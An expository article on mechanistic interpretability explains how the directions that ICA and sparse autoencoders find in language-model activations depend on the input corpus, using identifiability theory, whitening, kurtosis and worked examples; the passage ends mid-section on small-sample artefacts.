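# How the features identified in a neural network depend on the input data

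## How activation statistics single out a set of directions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result on. A layer's output for one input is called its activation, a vector h with d entries. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation at each layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, search these vectors for features, which are patterns a person can name, such as Turkish text or an unclosed bracket.

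Single entries of the vector often make poor features because they can respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) discusses the hypothesis that this happens because a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A network can do this if each feature has its own direction, not necessarily along a coordinate axis, and few features are active at a time. A direction is a unit vector v, and the value of an activation h along it is the scalar product ⟨v, h⟩. A space of several hundred dimensions has infinitely many directions, so any search needs a criterion. Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both use statistical criteria, favoring directions along which the activations are unusually non-Gaussian or sparse over some collection of inputs.

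### Why the weights leave the choice open

Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W. For any rotation matrix R, which satisfies RᵀR = I, we can replace h by R h and W by W Rᵀ. This changes the activation's coordinates but not the output, because W Rᵀ R h = W h. A linear layer therefore gives no reason to treat any one basis (a set of directions used as coordinates) as the real one.

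A function that acts on each entry separately makes the choice of axes matter. The ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, affects a rotated vector differently, so the axes matter for the neurons just behind a ReLU. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum to which each layer of a language model adds its result, has no such function, because the layers read from it and write to it through matrices. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the effect of rotating the stream in a model with 200 million parameters. In place of its usual normalisation, the model used a form of RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and works the same way after any rotation. They multiplied every matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, changed far less than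 it does between two training runs with different random seeds. *ARO* (2026) specifies that the same rotation R must be applied to the token embeddings, all the layers and the output head.

Trained models are less symmetric than this argument suggests. In a typical layer of their model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They suspected that the cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent showed no preferred axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also lists normalisation layers with a separate gain for each coordinate among the causes. Still, the preference looks like a by-product of training, because Elhage and colleagues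 found that models trained with random rotations at every read from and write to the stream learned as well as the original. Analysts therefore have to look for meaningful directions somewhere other than the axes.

### How averages over inputs pick a basis

Researchers usually use data to single out a set of directions. Let the input distribution D be a set of inputs with their frequencies. Running the network on inputs drawn from D produces activation vectors, whose distribution is called the activation distribution. E_D( ) denotes an average over this distribution.

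Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each activation vector h as a mixture of hidden, statistically independent sources s, written h = A s, where the mixing matrix A is fixed. Both A and s are unknown. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the standard illustration, in which two people talk at once and two microphones each record a weighted sum of their voices. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

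The usual procedure starts by centring the data: it computes the mean μ = E_D(h) and subtracts it. Whitening comes next. From the covariance matrix

Σ = E_D( (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ )

one computes z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ), a rescaled activation whose coordinates all have variance 1 and no correlation with one another. Both steps are averages over D.

Whitening determines the directions only up to a rotation. If U is any rotation, the covariance of the rotated data U z is U I Uᵀ = I, so they are also white, as Hyvärinen (2013) stresses in *Independent component analysis*. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, which comes to 294,528 for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose activations have 768 entries. If the activations were Gaussian, their statistics could not determine these angles, because a white Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction.

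The last step of ICA uses the fact that real activations are not Gaussian. The sum of two independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than either one, so a direction that mixes several sources tends to look more Gaussian than a direction that isolates one. ICA therefore chooses the rotation whose coordinates are, taken together, as non-Gaussian as possible.

The classical yardstick is excess kurtosis. For the values y = ⟨v, h⟩ along a direction v, with mean ȳ = E_D(y),

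κ(v) = E_D( (y − ȳ)⁴ ) / ( E_D( (y − ȳ)² ) )² − 3.

The excess kurtosis κ used in ICA is measured across inputs. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that stays near one value and occasionally jumps far away. (Elhage and colleagues also report a kurtosis, but they measure it across the entries of one activation to test for preferred axes.) Suppose a direction has the value 1 on some share of tokens and 0 on the rest. Then κ is about 995 if the share is one in a thousand, about 95 if it is one in a hundred, and 0.25 if it is one in five. A change in the mix of text can therefore change κ this much even if the network responds to each token in exactly the same way.

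Hyvärinen and Oja work out the two-source case. Let both sources have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis K, and consider a direction at an angle θ to the first source in the whitened space. The kurtosis along it is K(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which equals K when the direction lines up with either source and falls to K/2 halfway between them. If K is positive, rotating the direction to increase the kurtosis therefore leads to a source.

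Kurtosis uses a fourth power, so a few extreme inputs can determine the result. Practical versions of ICA therefore replace it with a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values. A common choice is to maximise the sum over coordinates of E_D( G(⟨w, z⟩) ), where G(u) = −log cosh u is a smoothed version of −|u|. Since the variance is fixed at 1, a coordinate scores well if it is near zero on most inputs and large on a few, which is roughly what people usually mean by sparsity.

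This search recovers the sources, up to sign, scale and order, if they meet certain conditions. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that if the data contain no independent sources, the search still returns a set of directions in which the data look least Gaussian. Statisticians call the search for such directions projection pursuit.

### The sparse autoencoder objective

ICA in its standard form finds at most d directions in d dimensions. If a layer holds more features than that, a larger dictionary is needed, and this is what a sparse autoencoder provides. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, a small network first computes c = ReLU(M h + b) and then the reconstruction ĥ = Mᵀc. Each row of M is a direction of unit length. The row together with its entry in c, which gives its activation on each input, is a latent. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

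E_D( ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁ ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of c, which are never negative, multiplied by a constant α that controls the strength of the penalty. When α is large enough, minimising the total favours reconstructing each activation from few latents. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a general form of this objective as an expectation over the distribution of activations on a large corpus. They also describe variants that drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of c for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150. These variants limit the number of active latents for each input separately, but training still minimises the average error over D.

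An SAE has much in common with ICA, although it does no whitening and its directions need not be perpendicular. Both methods reward quantities that are mostly near zero. Neither objective depends on the network's coordinate axes, so if all the activations are rotated by R, the best solution rotates by R too. Both methods use only the activations, not the weights that come after the layer.

### What a change in the directions can mean

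The set of directions can be written as F(f, D, method), where f is the network up to the chosen layer and D is the input data. When two analyses disagree, the cause may be a difference in the network, the data or the method.

Running the same network on a different dataset D produces a different cloud of activations, with its own mean, covariance and set of heavy-tailed directions.

The network may differ, as it does after fine-tuning or a new training run. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports an extreme case with nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained independently on the Pile, a large public text collection. An SAE fitted to one copy did worse on another than a constant guess would have. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, it explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The rotations between copies looked like random draws. So two networks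 can have very different directions simply because their coordinate frames differ, although the latents' firing patterns matched only partly even after the rotation.

The features may also differ because of the method, through the number of directions, the value of α or chance. ICA algorithms start from a random point and can stop at a local optimum. Hyvärinen recommends repeating the fit from many starting points and on resampled data, and trusting the components that recur. SAEs also vary between random seeds. Attributing a change to the data therefore requires holding the network and settings fixed, and showing that fits on two corpora differ more than two fits on the same corpus do.

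### One corpus, three models

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the fullest demonstration so far that ICA works on language models. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier used ICA as a baseline and found its directions mostly less interpretable than those of their SAEs. Liu and Han attribute much of that result to standard software working poorly on language-model activations.

They studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer of each model, they collected one million residual-stream activations at random token positions in Pile-10k, a small subset of the Pile. They scaled every activation to length 1 so that a few huge vectors would not dominate, then centred and whitened the activations and searched for the rotation. Only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers met the usual stopping rule, which requires every component to converge, when the activations were unscaled. With scaling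 and a fallback rule that requires 95 percent of components to converge, 10 layers passed. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components until the fit succeeded. These choices all belong to the "method" slot of F, and the scaling changes the cloud of activations before any average is taken.

They then measured excess kurtosis along three families of directions. Random directions were close to Gaussian, the decoder directions of publicly released SAEs had clearly heavier tails, and the ICA directions had the heaviest. This is expected for ICA, which maximises non-Gaussianity. The SAE result is more informative because the SAEs were not trained to maximise kurtosis. It suggests that the two methods respond to some of the same structure.

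To test whether the components had identifiable meanings, expert annotators examined 50 randomly chosen converged components from each model. They could label 142 of the 150, 127 with high confidence. A second expert wrote new test sentences for those 127 and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. One GPT-2 component, with a kurtosis of 298, responds to the word "after". Its score was −22.4 in a sentence about playing outside after homework and −1.0 in the same sentence with "when" instead of "after". Another responds to discussion of video games. It scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.16 on a sentence with the same grammar about waiting for dinner guests.

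The labels are good evidence that these directions are interpretable, but not that they reflect GPT-2 independently of the dataset. The gaming component's kurtosis of 31 depends on how much text about gaming Pile-10k contains, as well as on how the model processes that text. Liu and Han also found that components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context before they respond (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50), so selecting for high kurtosis tends to favor narrow, local patterns.

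The overlap with SAEs is partial. The median cosine similarity between an audited component and its nearest SAE direction was about 0.43, and the best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75. Each dictionary in Gemma Scope, the SAE collection for Gemma 2, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, while each ICA fit used one million activations. Because both the method and the data sample differ, the comparison does not show how much each contributes to the mismatch.

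A choice of D is easy to overlook, as a small inconsistency in Liu and Han's study shows. For the embedding layer, where a token's vector does not depend on context, they fitted ICA to the model's embedding table, which counts every token in the vocabulary once, however rare it is. In the other layers, tokens count as often as they occur in Pile-10k. Both weightings are reasonable, but they give the embedding layer a different input distribution from the other layers.

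Within each model, every residual-stream fit used the same corpus, so the study does not test whether the directions depend on the data, and Liu and Han do not claim that it does. They suggest that, because refitting ICA takes little compute, it could help find directions specific to a task or dataset. This assumes that at least some directions change with the data. For scientific data, Hyvärinen instead advises fitting separate datasets and treating the components that agree as real. The study leaves open whether GPT-2 Small would give the same directions on court rulings or Python code as on Pile-10k. If the directions differ, it is also unclear whether the features belong to the network, to the data, or only to the network paired with a distribution of inputs.

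## When the directions stay the same although the data change

Given enough data, ICA finds the same directions in court rulings and Python code if every activation on both kinds of text has the form h = A s, with the same invertible mixing matrix A and with independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. It recovers the columns of A from either corpus, even if the corpora differ in how often each source is active, how large its values are and how heavy its tails are.

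### The identifiability theorem

A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters is compatible with the distribution of the data. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved that ICA is identifiable apart from three harmless ambiguities. The theorem applies when h = A s, where A is square and invertible and the sources (the entries of s) are mutually independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian. If h = B y as well, where B is invertible and the entries of y are independent, then the columns of B are the columns of A up to order, sign and length. No amount of data can resolve these ambiguities because, for example, doubling a column and halving its source leaves h unchanged.

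Comon's proof relies on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, set it out as follows. Take independent quantities u₁, …, u_N and form two weighted sums,

x₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and x₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N.

If x₁ and x₂ are independent, then every uᵢ that enters both sums (so that aᵢbᵢ ≠ 0) is Gaussian or constant.

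The proof uses the characteristic function of each quantity, Φ(t) = E(e^(itu)), which determines its distribution completely. Characteristic functions of independent quantities multiply, so their logarithms ψ add up, and the independence of x₁ and x₂ implies

Σᵢ ψᵢ(aᵢt₁ + bᵢt₂) = g₁(t₁) + g₂(t₂)

for some functions g₁ and g₂. Each term on the left with aᵢbᵢ ≠ 0 depends on t₁ and t₂ jointly, while the right side splits into a part for t₁ and a part for t₂. Only polynomials ψᵢ allow this, and only Gaussian and constant quantities have a polynomial ψ.

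A shorter argument works for heavy-tailed sources. Let kᵢ be the fourth cumulant of uᵢ, which is its excess kurtosis multiplied by the square of its variance. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, their mixed fourth cumulant, Σᵢ aᵢ²bᵢ²kᵢ, is zero. When every kᵢ is positive, this requires aᵢbᵢ = 0 for each i, so no source enters both x₁ and x₂. If one source is Gaussian, its k is zero, so this condition doesn't prevent it from entering both. But x₁ and x₂ must also be uncorrelated, which means Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ var(uᵢ) = 0. The other sources' terms are already zero, so the Gaussian source's term must be zero too. The terms of two Gaussian sources could cancel, which is why the theorem allows only one.

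To apply this to ICA, we write the second decomposition as y = M s with M = B⁻¹A. The entries of y are independent weighted sums of the sources, so each source can appear in only one of them, and M can only reorder and rescale the sources. Pavan and Miranda point out that the entries of y need only be pairwise independent. If several sources are Gaussian, the non-Gaussian ones remain identifiable and only the Gaussian ones mix with one another, according to the 2001 textbook by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja.

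### Why the result survives a change of whitening

The theorem applies to each input distribution D separately. If another distribution has the same A and meets the same conditions, the fits to both distributions must return the columns of A. If a feature becomes more or less common, its excess kurtosis changes, which affects how easily ICA finds the direction but not the direction itself.

Hyvärinen and his coauthors illustrate this with two pairs of sources, one with flat distributions and the other with sharply peaked ones. They mix both pairs with the same matrix, and because all the sources have variance 1, the whitening step is also the same. They then plot the kurtosis along every direction of the whitened plane. The kurtosis is negative everywhere for the flat sources and positive everywhere for the peaked ones, but for both pairs its absolute value is largest at the same two angles,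 about 57 and 149 degrees.

If the variances of the sources change, the whitening changes too. Take two sources with columns a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which point at 0 and 53.1 degrees. With source variances v₁ and v₂, the covariance matrix of the activations is

Σ = v₁a₁a₁ᵀ + v₂a₂a₂ᵀ = [[v₁ + 0.36v₂, 0.48v₂], [0.48v₂, 0.64v₂]].

The table compares three data sets that differ only in v₁ and v₂. It also gives the leading principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance and the first of the perpendicular eigenvectors of Σ.

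| Source variances | Leading principal component | Sources after whitening | ICA directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 26.6° | −18.4° and 71.6° | 0° and 53.1° |
| 4 and 1 | 7.2° | −12.1° and 77.9° | 0° and 53.1° |
| 1 and 4 | 45.9° | −24.8° and 65.2° | 0° and 53.1° |

Whitening makes the two source directions perpendicular, but their angles after whitening depend on the variances. ICA finds these angles, so it returns a different rotation for each data set. Let qᵢ be the unit vector it finds for source i. Undoing the whitening gives Σ^(1/2)qᵢ = √vᵢ aᵢ. Σ^(1/2) and qᵢ both depend on the data, but their product always points along aᵢ, and only its length changes. Changing the sources' means does not affect the directions either, because it shifts the activations without rotating them, and centring removes the shift.

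Principal components, by contrast, can change even when the columns of A stay the same. Comon describes principal component analysis as a method that can impose independence only up to second order, which makes its directions perpendicular. The columns in the example are 53 degrees apart, so no perpendicular pair can match both of them, and the leading component turns towards the column of whichever source has more variance. If the columns were perpendicular, the principal components would match them whenever the variances differed. So if a layer's principal components differ between court rulings and Python code, a change in how often the features occur would be enough to explain this, even if every feature kept its direction.

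The invariance covers the rows of A⁻¹ as well as the columns of A. A column is the direction that a source adds to the activation, and a row is the set of weights that recovers the source from the activation. In the example, the row for the first source is (1, −0.75), which gives zero on a₂. When only some columns of A are shared, a source's row can change even if its column does not. If a₂ moved to (0, 1) and a₁ stayed the same, the row for the first source would become (1, 0). *Time dependent demixing of task relevant EEG signals* applies this distinction to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Some of the columns are expected to change between a training session and a later one, so the paper proposes keeping the columns of the relevant sources fixed instead of their rows. A search for features that two corpora share should likewise compare columns.

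### What a second data set adds

A change of data can even help to identify the directions. A second covariance matrix can settle the rotation that whitening leaves open, which ICA otherwise has to find from non-Gaussianity. Let C₁ and C₂ be the covariances of two data sets that share A, and let V₁ and V₂ be the diagonal matrices of their source variances. Then C₁ = A V₁ Aᵀ and C₂ = A V₂ Aᵀ, so

C₂C₁⁻¹ = A V₂V₁⁻¹ A⁻¹.

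The columns of A are therefore the eigenvectors of C₂C₁⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the source variances. The first two data sets in the table give

C₂C₁⁻¹ = [[4, −2.25], [0, 1]].

Multiplying (1, 0) by this matrix gives (4, 0), and multiplying (0.6, 0.8) leaves it unchanged, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. The first source therefore has four times as much variance in the second data set as in the first, and the other source has the same variance in both.

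For this calculation, the sources must be uncorrelated within each data set, and their variance ratios must all differ. The sources can be Gaussian, and they need not be independent. If every source's variance doubled, C₂C₁⁻¹ would be twice the identity matrix, and every vector would be an eigenvector.

The idea comes from signal processing, where the two data sets are usually two stretches of one recording. Matsuoka and colleagues (1995), in *A Neural-Net for Blind Separation of Nonstationary Signals*, trained a network to separate signals whose variance changes over time. *Blind source separation of non-stationary sources using second-order statistics* shows that sources can be identified from correlations alone if their power changes, as it does in speech. Pham and Cardoso (2001), in *Blind separation of instantaneous mixtures of nonstationary sources*, derived practical algorithms from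 maximum likelihood, including one that uses a single matrix to diagonalise a set of covariance matrices as nearly as possible. Hyvärinen and Morioka extended the approach to nonlinear mixtures in 2016 by training a network to predict which time segment a data point came from.

A text corpus also has variation of this kind. For example, a feature for video games is active in some documents and inactive in others. *Blind source separation by nonstationarity of variance* (Hyvärinen, 2001) used such variation within a single recording. If a source is active in bursts, its squared values at neighbouring times are correlated, and the direction with the strongest correlation isolates a source. Liu and Han drew their activations from random token positions and used only the overall distribution, so their fits did not use correlations between neighbouring positions.

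*Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition* (Parra and Sajda, 2003) shows that non-Gaussianity, changing variance and correlations over time can each supply the second matrix in the same eigenvalue problem. On artificial mixtures of speech and on real EEG recordings, Parra and Sajda recovered the same sources under all three assumptions. A proof in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* suggests why non-Gaussianity can play the same role as changing variance. It starts from the fact that the entries of a random vector are independent exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of its log density is diagonal at every point. This matrix is the same everywhere for Gaussian data, but for non-Gaussian data it varies from point to point, much as the covariance varies between data sets, and each new value further constrains A.

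Parra and Sajda warn that the two-matrix method is not robust to estimation errors. Two covariance matrices contain d(d + 1) numbers, and the method has to estimate equally many unknowns (d² entries of A and d variance ratios), so there is no extra data to average out errors. The error in the estimated axes is also larger when the variance ratios are closer together. Suppose that after whitening with C₁, the second covariance has an error of 0.05 in its off-diagonal entry, measured along the true source axes. With variance ratios of 4 and 1, the estimated axes in the whitened plane turn by about 1 degree. With ratios of 1.1 and 1, they turn by 22.5 degrees.

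Any two covariance matrices of full rank have some matrix A that fits both, whether or not the data sets share one, so the calculation returns directions for court rulings and Python code even if their features have nothing in common. A third data set makes the assumption of a shared A testable. In the example, combining the third row of the table with the first gives [[1, 2.25], [0, 4]], which has the same two eigenvectors as before. If the eigenvectors disagreed by more than sampling error could explain, the three data sets could not all have uncorrelated sources and the same A.

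### Agreement between fits as a test

A more direct check, which Hyvärinen advises, is to fit each data set separately and see which directions recur. *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2011) turns this check into a significance test for recordings from several people or sessions. The test compares the columns of the estimated mixing matrices, groups similar columns from different data sets, and counts a component as significant if it appears in at least two data sets.

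The test needs a definition of how similar two columns would be by chance. Hyvärinen's null hypothesis is that whitening worked but the rotation that followed was completely random. If γ is the absolute cosine similarity of two columns, measured in coordinates that give all directions equal weight, then under this hypothesis

t = γ√(d − 1) / √(1 − γ²)

follows Student's t-distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. The number of comparisons requires a correction. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar limit the probability of declaring even one false group, and apply a looser limit when they add further components to an existing group. On magnetic recordings of brain activity from 11 people, reduced to 64 dimensions, they found 43 groups at the 5 percent level.

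In a language model, a match between two columns could be statistically significant even if the columns were far from identical. Two fits with 768 components each, as for GPT-2 Small, give 589,824 pairs of columns. After the strict correction, a cosine similarity of about 0.19 is significant at the 5 percent level, although the two directions are then 79 degrees apart. A study therefore has to report the similarity along with its significance to show whether the fits recovered the same column.

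The null hypothesis also assumes that all the data sets share one whitening matrix. This may be reasonable for repeated sessions of one experiment, but it fails for two corpora with different feature frequencies. In the table, the first source lies at −12.1 degrees in one whitened plane and at −24.8 degrees in another, although its column is identical in both. Comparing corpora therefore requires undoing the whitening and then measuring all the columns with the same metric.

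When the directions disagree, the test alone cannot show why. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, write that the algorithm may have failed or the underlying data may really differ. Splitting a single corpus randomly in half helps to distinguish these explanations, because any disagreement between the halves comes from sampling or from the algorithm.

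Finding the same directions in different datasets does not prove that the sources are independent. Hyvärinen explains that independence imposes infinitely many constraints, and a linear transformation has too few parameters to satisfy them for arbitrary data. He adds that ICA often works in practice despite some dependence between the sources. A direction that recurs on very different corpora is thus a reproducible property of the activations, even where the model h = A s holds only approximately.

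If the basis moves when one refits ICA on new data, either the estimate is noisy or at least one of these conditions fails:

- Both data sets have the same mixing matrix A, so that a source adds the same direction to the activation wherever it is active.
- A is square and invertible, so there are exactly as many sources as dimensions.
- The sources are independent of one another in each data set.
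- At most one source is Gaussian in each data set, and none is constant. A feature that never occurs in a corpus is constant there, and no method can find its direction from that corpus.

Keeping the network's weights fixed makes the first condition more plausible but does not guarantee it, because the activations may still not be a linear mixture of independent sources.

The measure of non-Gaussianity can be a source of noise, as can small samples and local optima. A feature that is on for about 21 percent of tokens and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of zero. It is not Gaussian, so the theorem still covers it, but a search that relies on kurtosis gets no signal from it.

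Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't use a square matrix, and whether their larger dictionaries are unique depends on other conditions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data from one distribution give approximately the same directions and activations, up to order and sign. They argue that standard SAEs often don't meet this definition, and that the latents' activations can be undetermined even when the dictionary is stable.

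## How a change of data moves the directions

A network's fixed weights determine its activation for each input, but not how features vary together across a corpus. Court rulings and Python code can violate different conditions of the identifiability theorem, so ICA may return different directions for each. Sometimes the new data lack the information needed to determine a direction. In other cases the data contain it, but the algorithm cannot use it or the sample is too small.

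### Features that combine differently

Suppose a network represents one feature along the horizontal axis of a plane and another along the vertical axis. On one corpus, the activations fall equally often on each of the four points (±1, ±1), so the two features are independent. On a second corpus, they fall equally often on (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), so exactly one feature is active at a time.

Both sets of points have mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance, so whitening changes neither of them and principal component analysis cannot distinguish them. But the second set is the first one turned by 45 degrees, so the independent axes turn too, from the horizontal and vertical axes on the first corpus to the diagonals on the second. The textbook by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja uses a scaled copy of the second set to show that uncorrelated quantities can be dependent. If x and y were independent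 in the second set, the average of x²y² would equal the average of x² times the average of y², which is 1. It is 0, because one coordinate is always zero.

Sparse coding, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, favours directions along which the values are small on average. On the first corpus, the mean absolute value along a direction at angle θ is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which is lowest on the diagonals. Sparse coding therefore chooses the opposite pair of axes from ICA on each corpus:

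| Corpus | Axes | Independent | Excess kurtosis | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±1) | Horizontal and vertical | Yes | −2 | 1 |
| (±1, ±1) | Diagonals | No | −1 | 0.71 |
| (±√2, 0), (0, ±√2) | Horizontal and vertical | No | −1 | 0.71 |
| (±√2, 0), (0, ±√2) | Diagonals | Yes | −2 | 1 |

The same is true of an SAE with four latents. On the first corpus, latents along the diagonals rebuild each point with one active latent and a penalty of α√2, while latents along the horizontal and vertical axes need two active latents and a penalty of 2α. So on the first corpus ICA recovers the directions the network writes to, and on the second corpus sparse coding recovers them.

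Some versions of ICA would also choose the sparse axes here, because they maximise the average of −log cosh, which is −0.39 along the sparse axes and −0.43 along the independent ones. Hyvärinen and his coauthors prove that, for any smooth function of this kind, sources with some distributions lie at its maxima and sources with other distributions lie at its minima. Heavy-tailed sources lie at the maxima of −log cosh, while a source that is +1 or −1 with equal probability lies at a minimum. Adaptive algorithms therefore estimate from the data whether to look for maxima or minima.

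The axes can also jump when the mix of text changes slightly. If a share λ of the data comes from the first corpus and the rest from the second, the excess kurtosis at angle θ is

κ(θ) = −1.5 − (λ − ½) cos 4θ.

The absolute value of κ peaks on the horizontal and vertical axes when λ is above one half, and on the diagonals when λ is below one half. Lowering λ from 51 to 49 percent therefore rotates the axes that ICA returns by 45 degrees. At exactly one half, κ is −1.5 in every direction. ICA returns a pair of axes even though no independent axes exist when λ is strictly between 0 and 1, because the eight points lie on a circle and independent coordinates would require them to form a rectangular grid.

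### Features without a direction of their own

Take a corpus of English novels and French court rulings. The features for French text and for legal text are then either both on or both off. If their columns in the mixing matrix are a₁ and a₂ and they share the value s, together they add

a₁s + a₂s = (a₁ + a₂)s

to the activation. Only the combined direction a₁ + a₂ can be found. With the columns used in the earlier example, at 0 and 53.1 degrees, it lies at 26.6 degrees. If the second feature were always twice as strong as the first, it would lie at 36.0 degrees. More novels and rulings of the same two kinds would not separate the features, but French novels or English rulings would.

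An SAE's penalty also favors merging the pair. In this example, the penalty is 1.79 per unit of s when one latent rebuilds the combined contribution, and 2 when separate latents do.

Two features can also occur on the same tokens with strengths that vary separately. The activations then spread over a plane instead of a line, but the features are still dependent because they switch on together. If the strengths are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the whitened activations have the same distribution in every direction of the plane, so ICA can find the plane but no axes within it. If the features are on for 1 percent of tokens, the excess kurtosis is 297 in all of these directions, so high kurtosis doesn't guarantee that the data determine a direction.

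A feature is silent on D if it never varies there. This includes features that never occur in D and features that are always on at the same strength. For example, a feature for English may add the same vector to every activation on a corpus of English text, and centring removes that vector.

In the exact model h = A s, each silent source reduces the dimension of the activations by one, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. An analyst can drop the empty dimension with principal components, and ICA can then find the columns of A for the remaining sources. Real activations usually vary slightly in every dimension, so a fit with the full number of components returns another direction in place of the missing one. According to the textbook, dropping low-variance dimensions can also discard weak sources. A feature that occurs in a corpus may therefore be lost because it is weak there.

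A rare feature can be active on D but never appear in a sample from it. If a feature occurs on one token in a million, a random sample of a million tokens has a 37 percent chance of missing it. More data of the same kind would reduce that chance.

ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. A feature might have small Gaussian fluctuations on all text and large values only on computer code. On a corpus without code, only the fluctuations remain. If this happens to two features, the axes ICA returns in the plane they span are arbitrary and can change from one fit to the next.

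Common measures of agreement can hide this. Researchers often count two directions as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In a whitened plane, any direction lies within 45 degrees of one of two perpendicular axes, so its similarity to that axis is at least 0.707. Arbitrary axes in a Gaussian plane would therefore always count as matching, and so would the two answers in the four-point example. In a Gaussian subspace of 50 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

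In a plane where the activations are Gaussian, more data from the same distribution cannot determine the feature axes, but a second corpus can if the ratio of the variances along those axes is different. If the features are active in bursts, the timing of the bursts can also determine the axes.

### Features that change in frequency

Consider a feature that has the value 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its variance is q = p(1 − p) and its fourth central moment is q(1 − 3q), so its excess kurtosis is

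κ = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)).

As the feature becomes more common, its excess kurtosis falls to zero at p ≈ 0.211 and reaches −2 at p = 0.5. It then rises, crossing zero again at p ≈ 0.789, because a feature that is nearly always on has the same kurtosis as one that is nearly always off.

Suppose two independent features are each on for 21.1 percent of tokens. Their kurtosis is zero along every direction of the whitened plane, as it would be for two Gaussian sources, so an estimator that relies on kurtosis cannot find the source directions. The features are still identifiable, because the activations fall on only four points, which form a square whose sides are parallel to those directions.

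If only one feature has zero kurtosis, even a search based on kurtosis can find it by elimination. Once the other d − 1 directions are known, only one perpendicular direction remains in the whitened space. With two or more such features, the search needs another statistic. Skewness, the average cubed value after standardising, works here. It is 1.41 along each source and falls to 1 halfway between them. An approximation in the textbook measures non-Gaussianity as

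J ≈ (skewness)²/12 + κ²/48.

The first term, skewness, is zero for symmetric distributions, so for these the measure amounts to squared kurtosis. For on/off features, the skewness term can determine whether a direction is found.

Replacing kurtosis with −log cosh moves the blind spot to a frequency of about 22.5 percent. After standardising, an on/off feature active on that share of tokens has the same average log cosh as a Gaussian. As an on/off feature's frequency rises from 1 to 50 percent, it moves from the sources found at maxima to those found at minima, so it must cross a boundary between the two.

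The exact frequency depends on how the feature's strength varies. The 21.1 percent figure is for features that have the same strength whenever they are on. If the strength instead follows an exponential distribution when the feature is on, the excess kurtosis is at least 6 at every frequency.

An experiment from brain imaging research separates the two kinds of failure. In 2009, Daubechies and colleagues argued that two popular ICA algorithms find sparse sources rather than independent ones, partly because the algorithms failed on some artificial brain maps. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013). They generated pairs of independent sources, each a mixture of an active and a background distribution, and varied the share of active samples. They then compared FastICA, a widely used algorithm,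 with ICA-EBM, which adapts to a wider range of distributions. Their error measure runs from 0 to 1, and they count values below 0.1 as good.

With a small active region, the sources had kurtosis of 0.88 and 0.81, and FastICA and ICA-EBM both had errors of about 0.04. With a large region, the kurtosis fell to 0.001 and 0.076. FastICA's error rose to 0.310, but ICA-EBM's was only 0.009. The sources were still identifiable, so the low kurtosis was a problem only for FastICA. With an even larger region, the kurtosis rose to 5.6 and FastICA's error dropped to 0.018. This last case was the least sparse by the measure that Daubechies and colleagues had used, which is good evidence against their explanation.

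Features near a blind spot are also harder to locate precisely. For a search based on kurtosis (κ), a formula in the textbook implies that the variance of the estimated direction is proportional to 1/κ² if the other moments in the formula stay the same. A feature with a tenth of the kurtosis then needs a hundred times as many activations for the same precision, and if the kurtosis is exactly zero, more data doesn't help.

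### Directions that a small sample creates

A small sample can also make ICA return directions that reflect no feature. The textbook gives the example of 1,000 values with variance 1, one of which equals 10. That value alone makes the excess kurtosis at least 10⁴/1,000 − 3 = 7.

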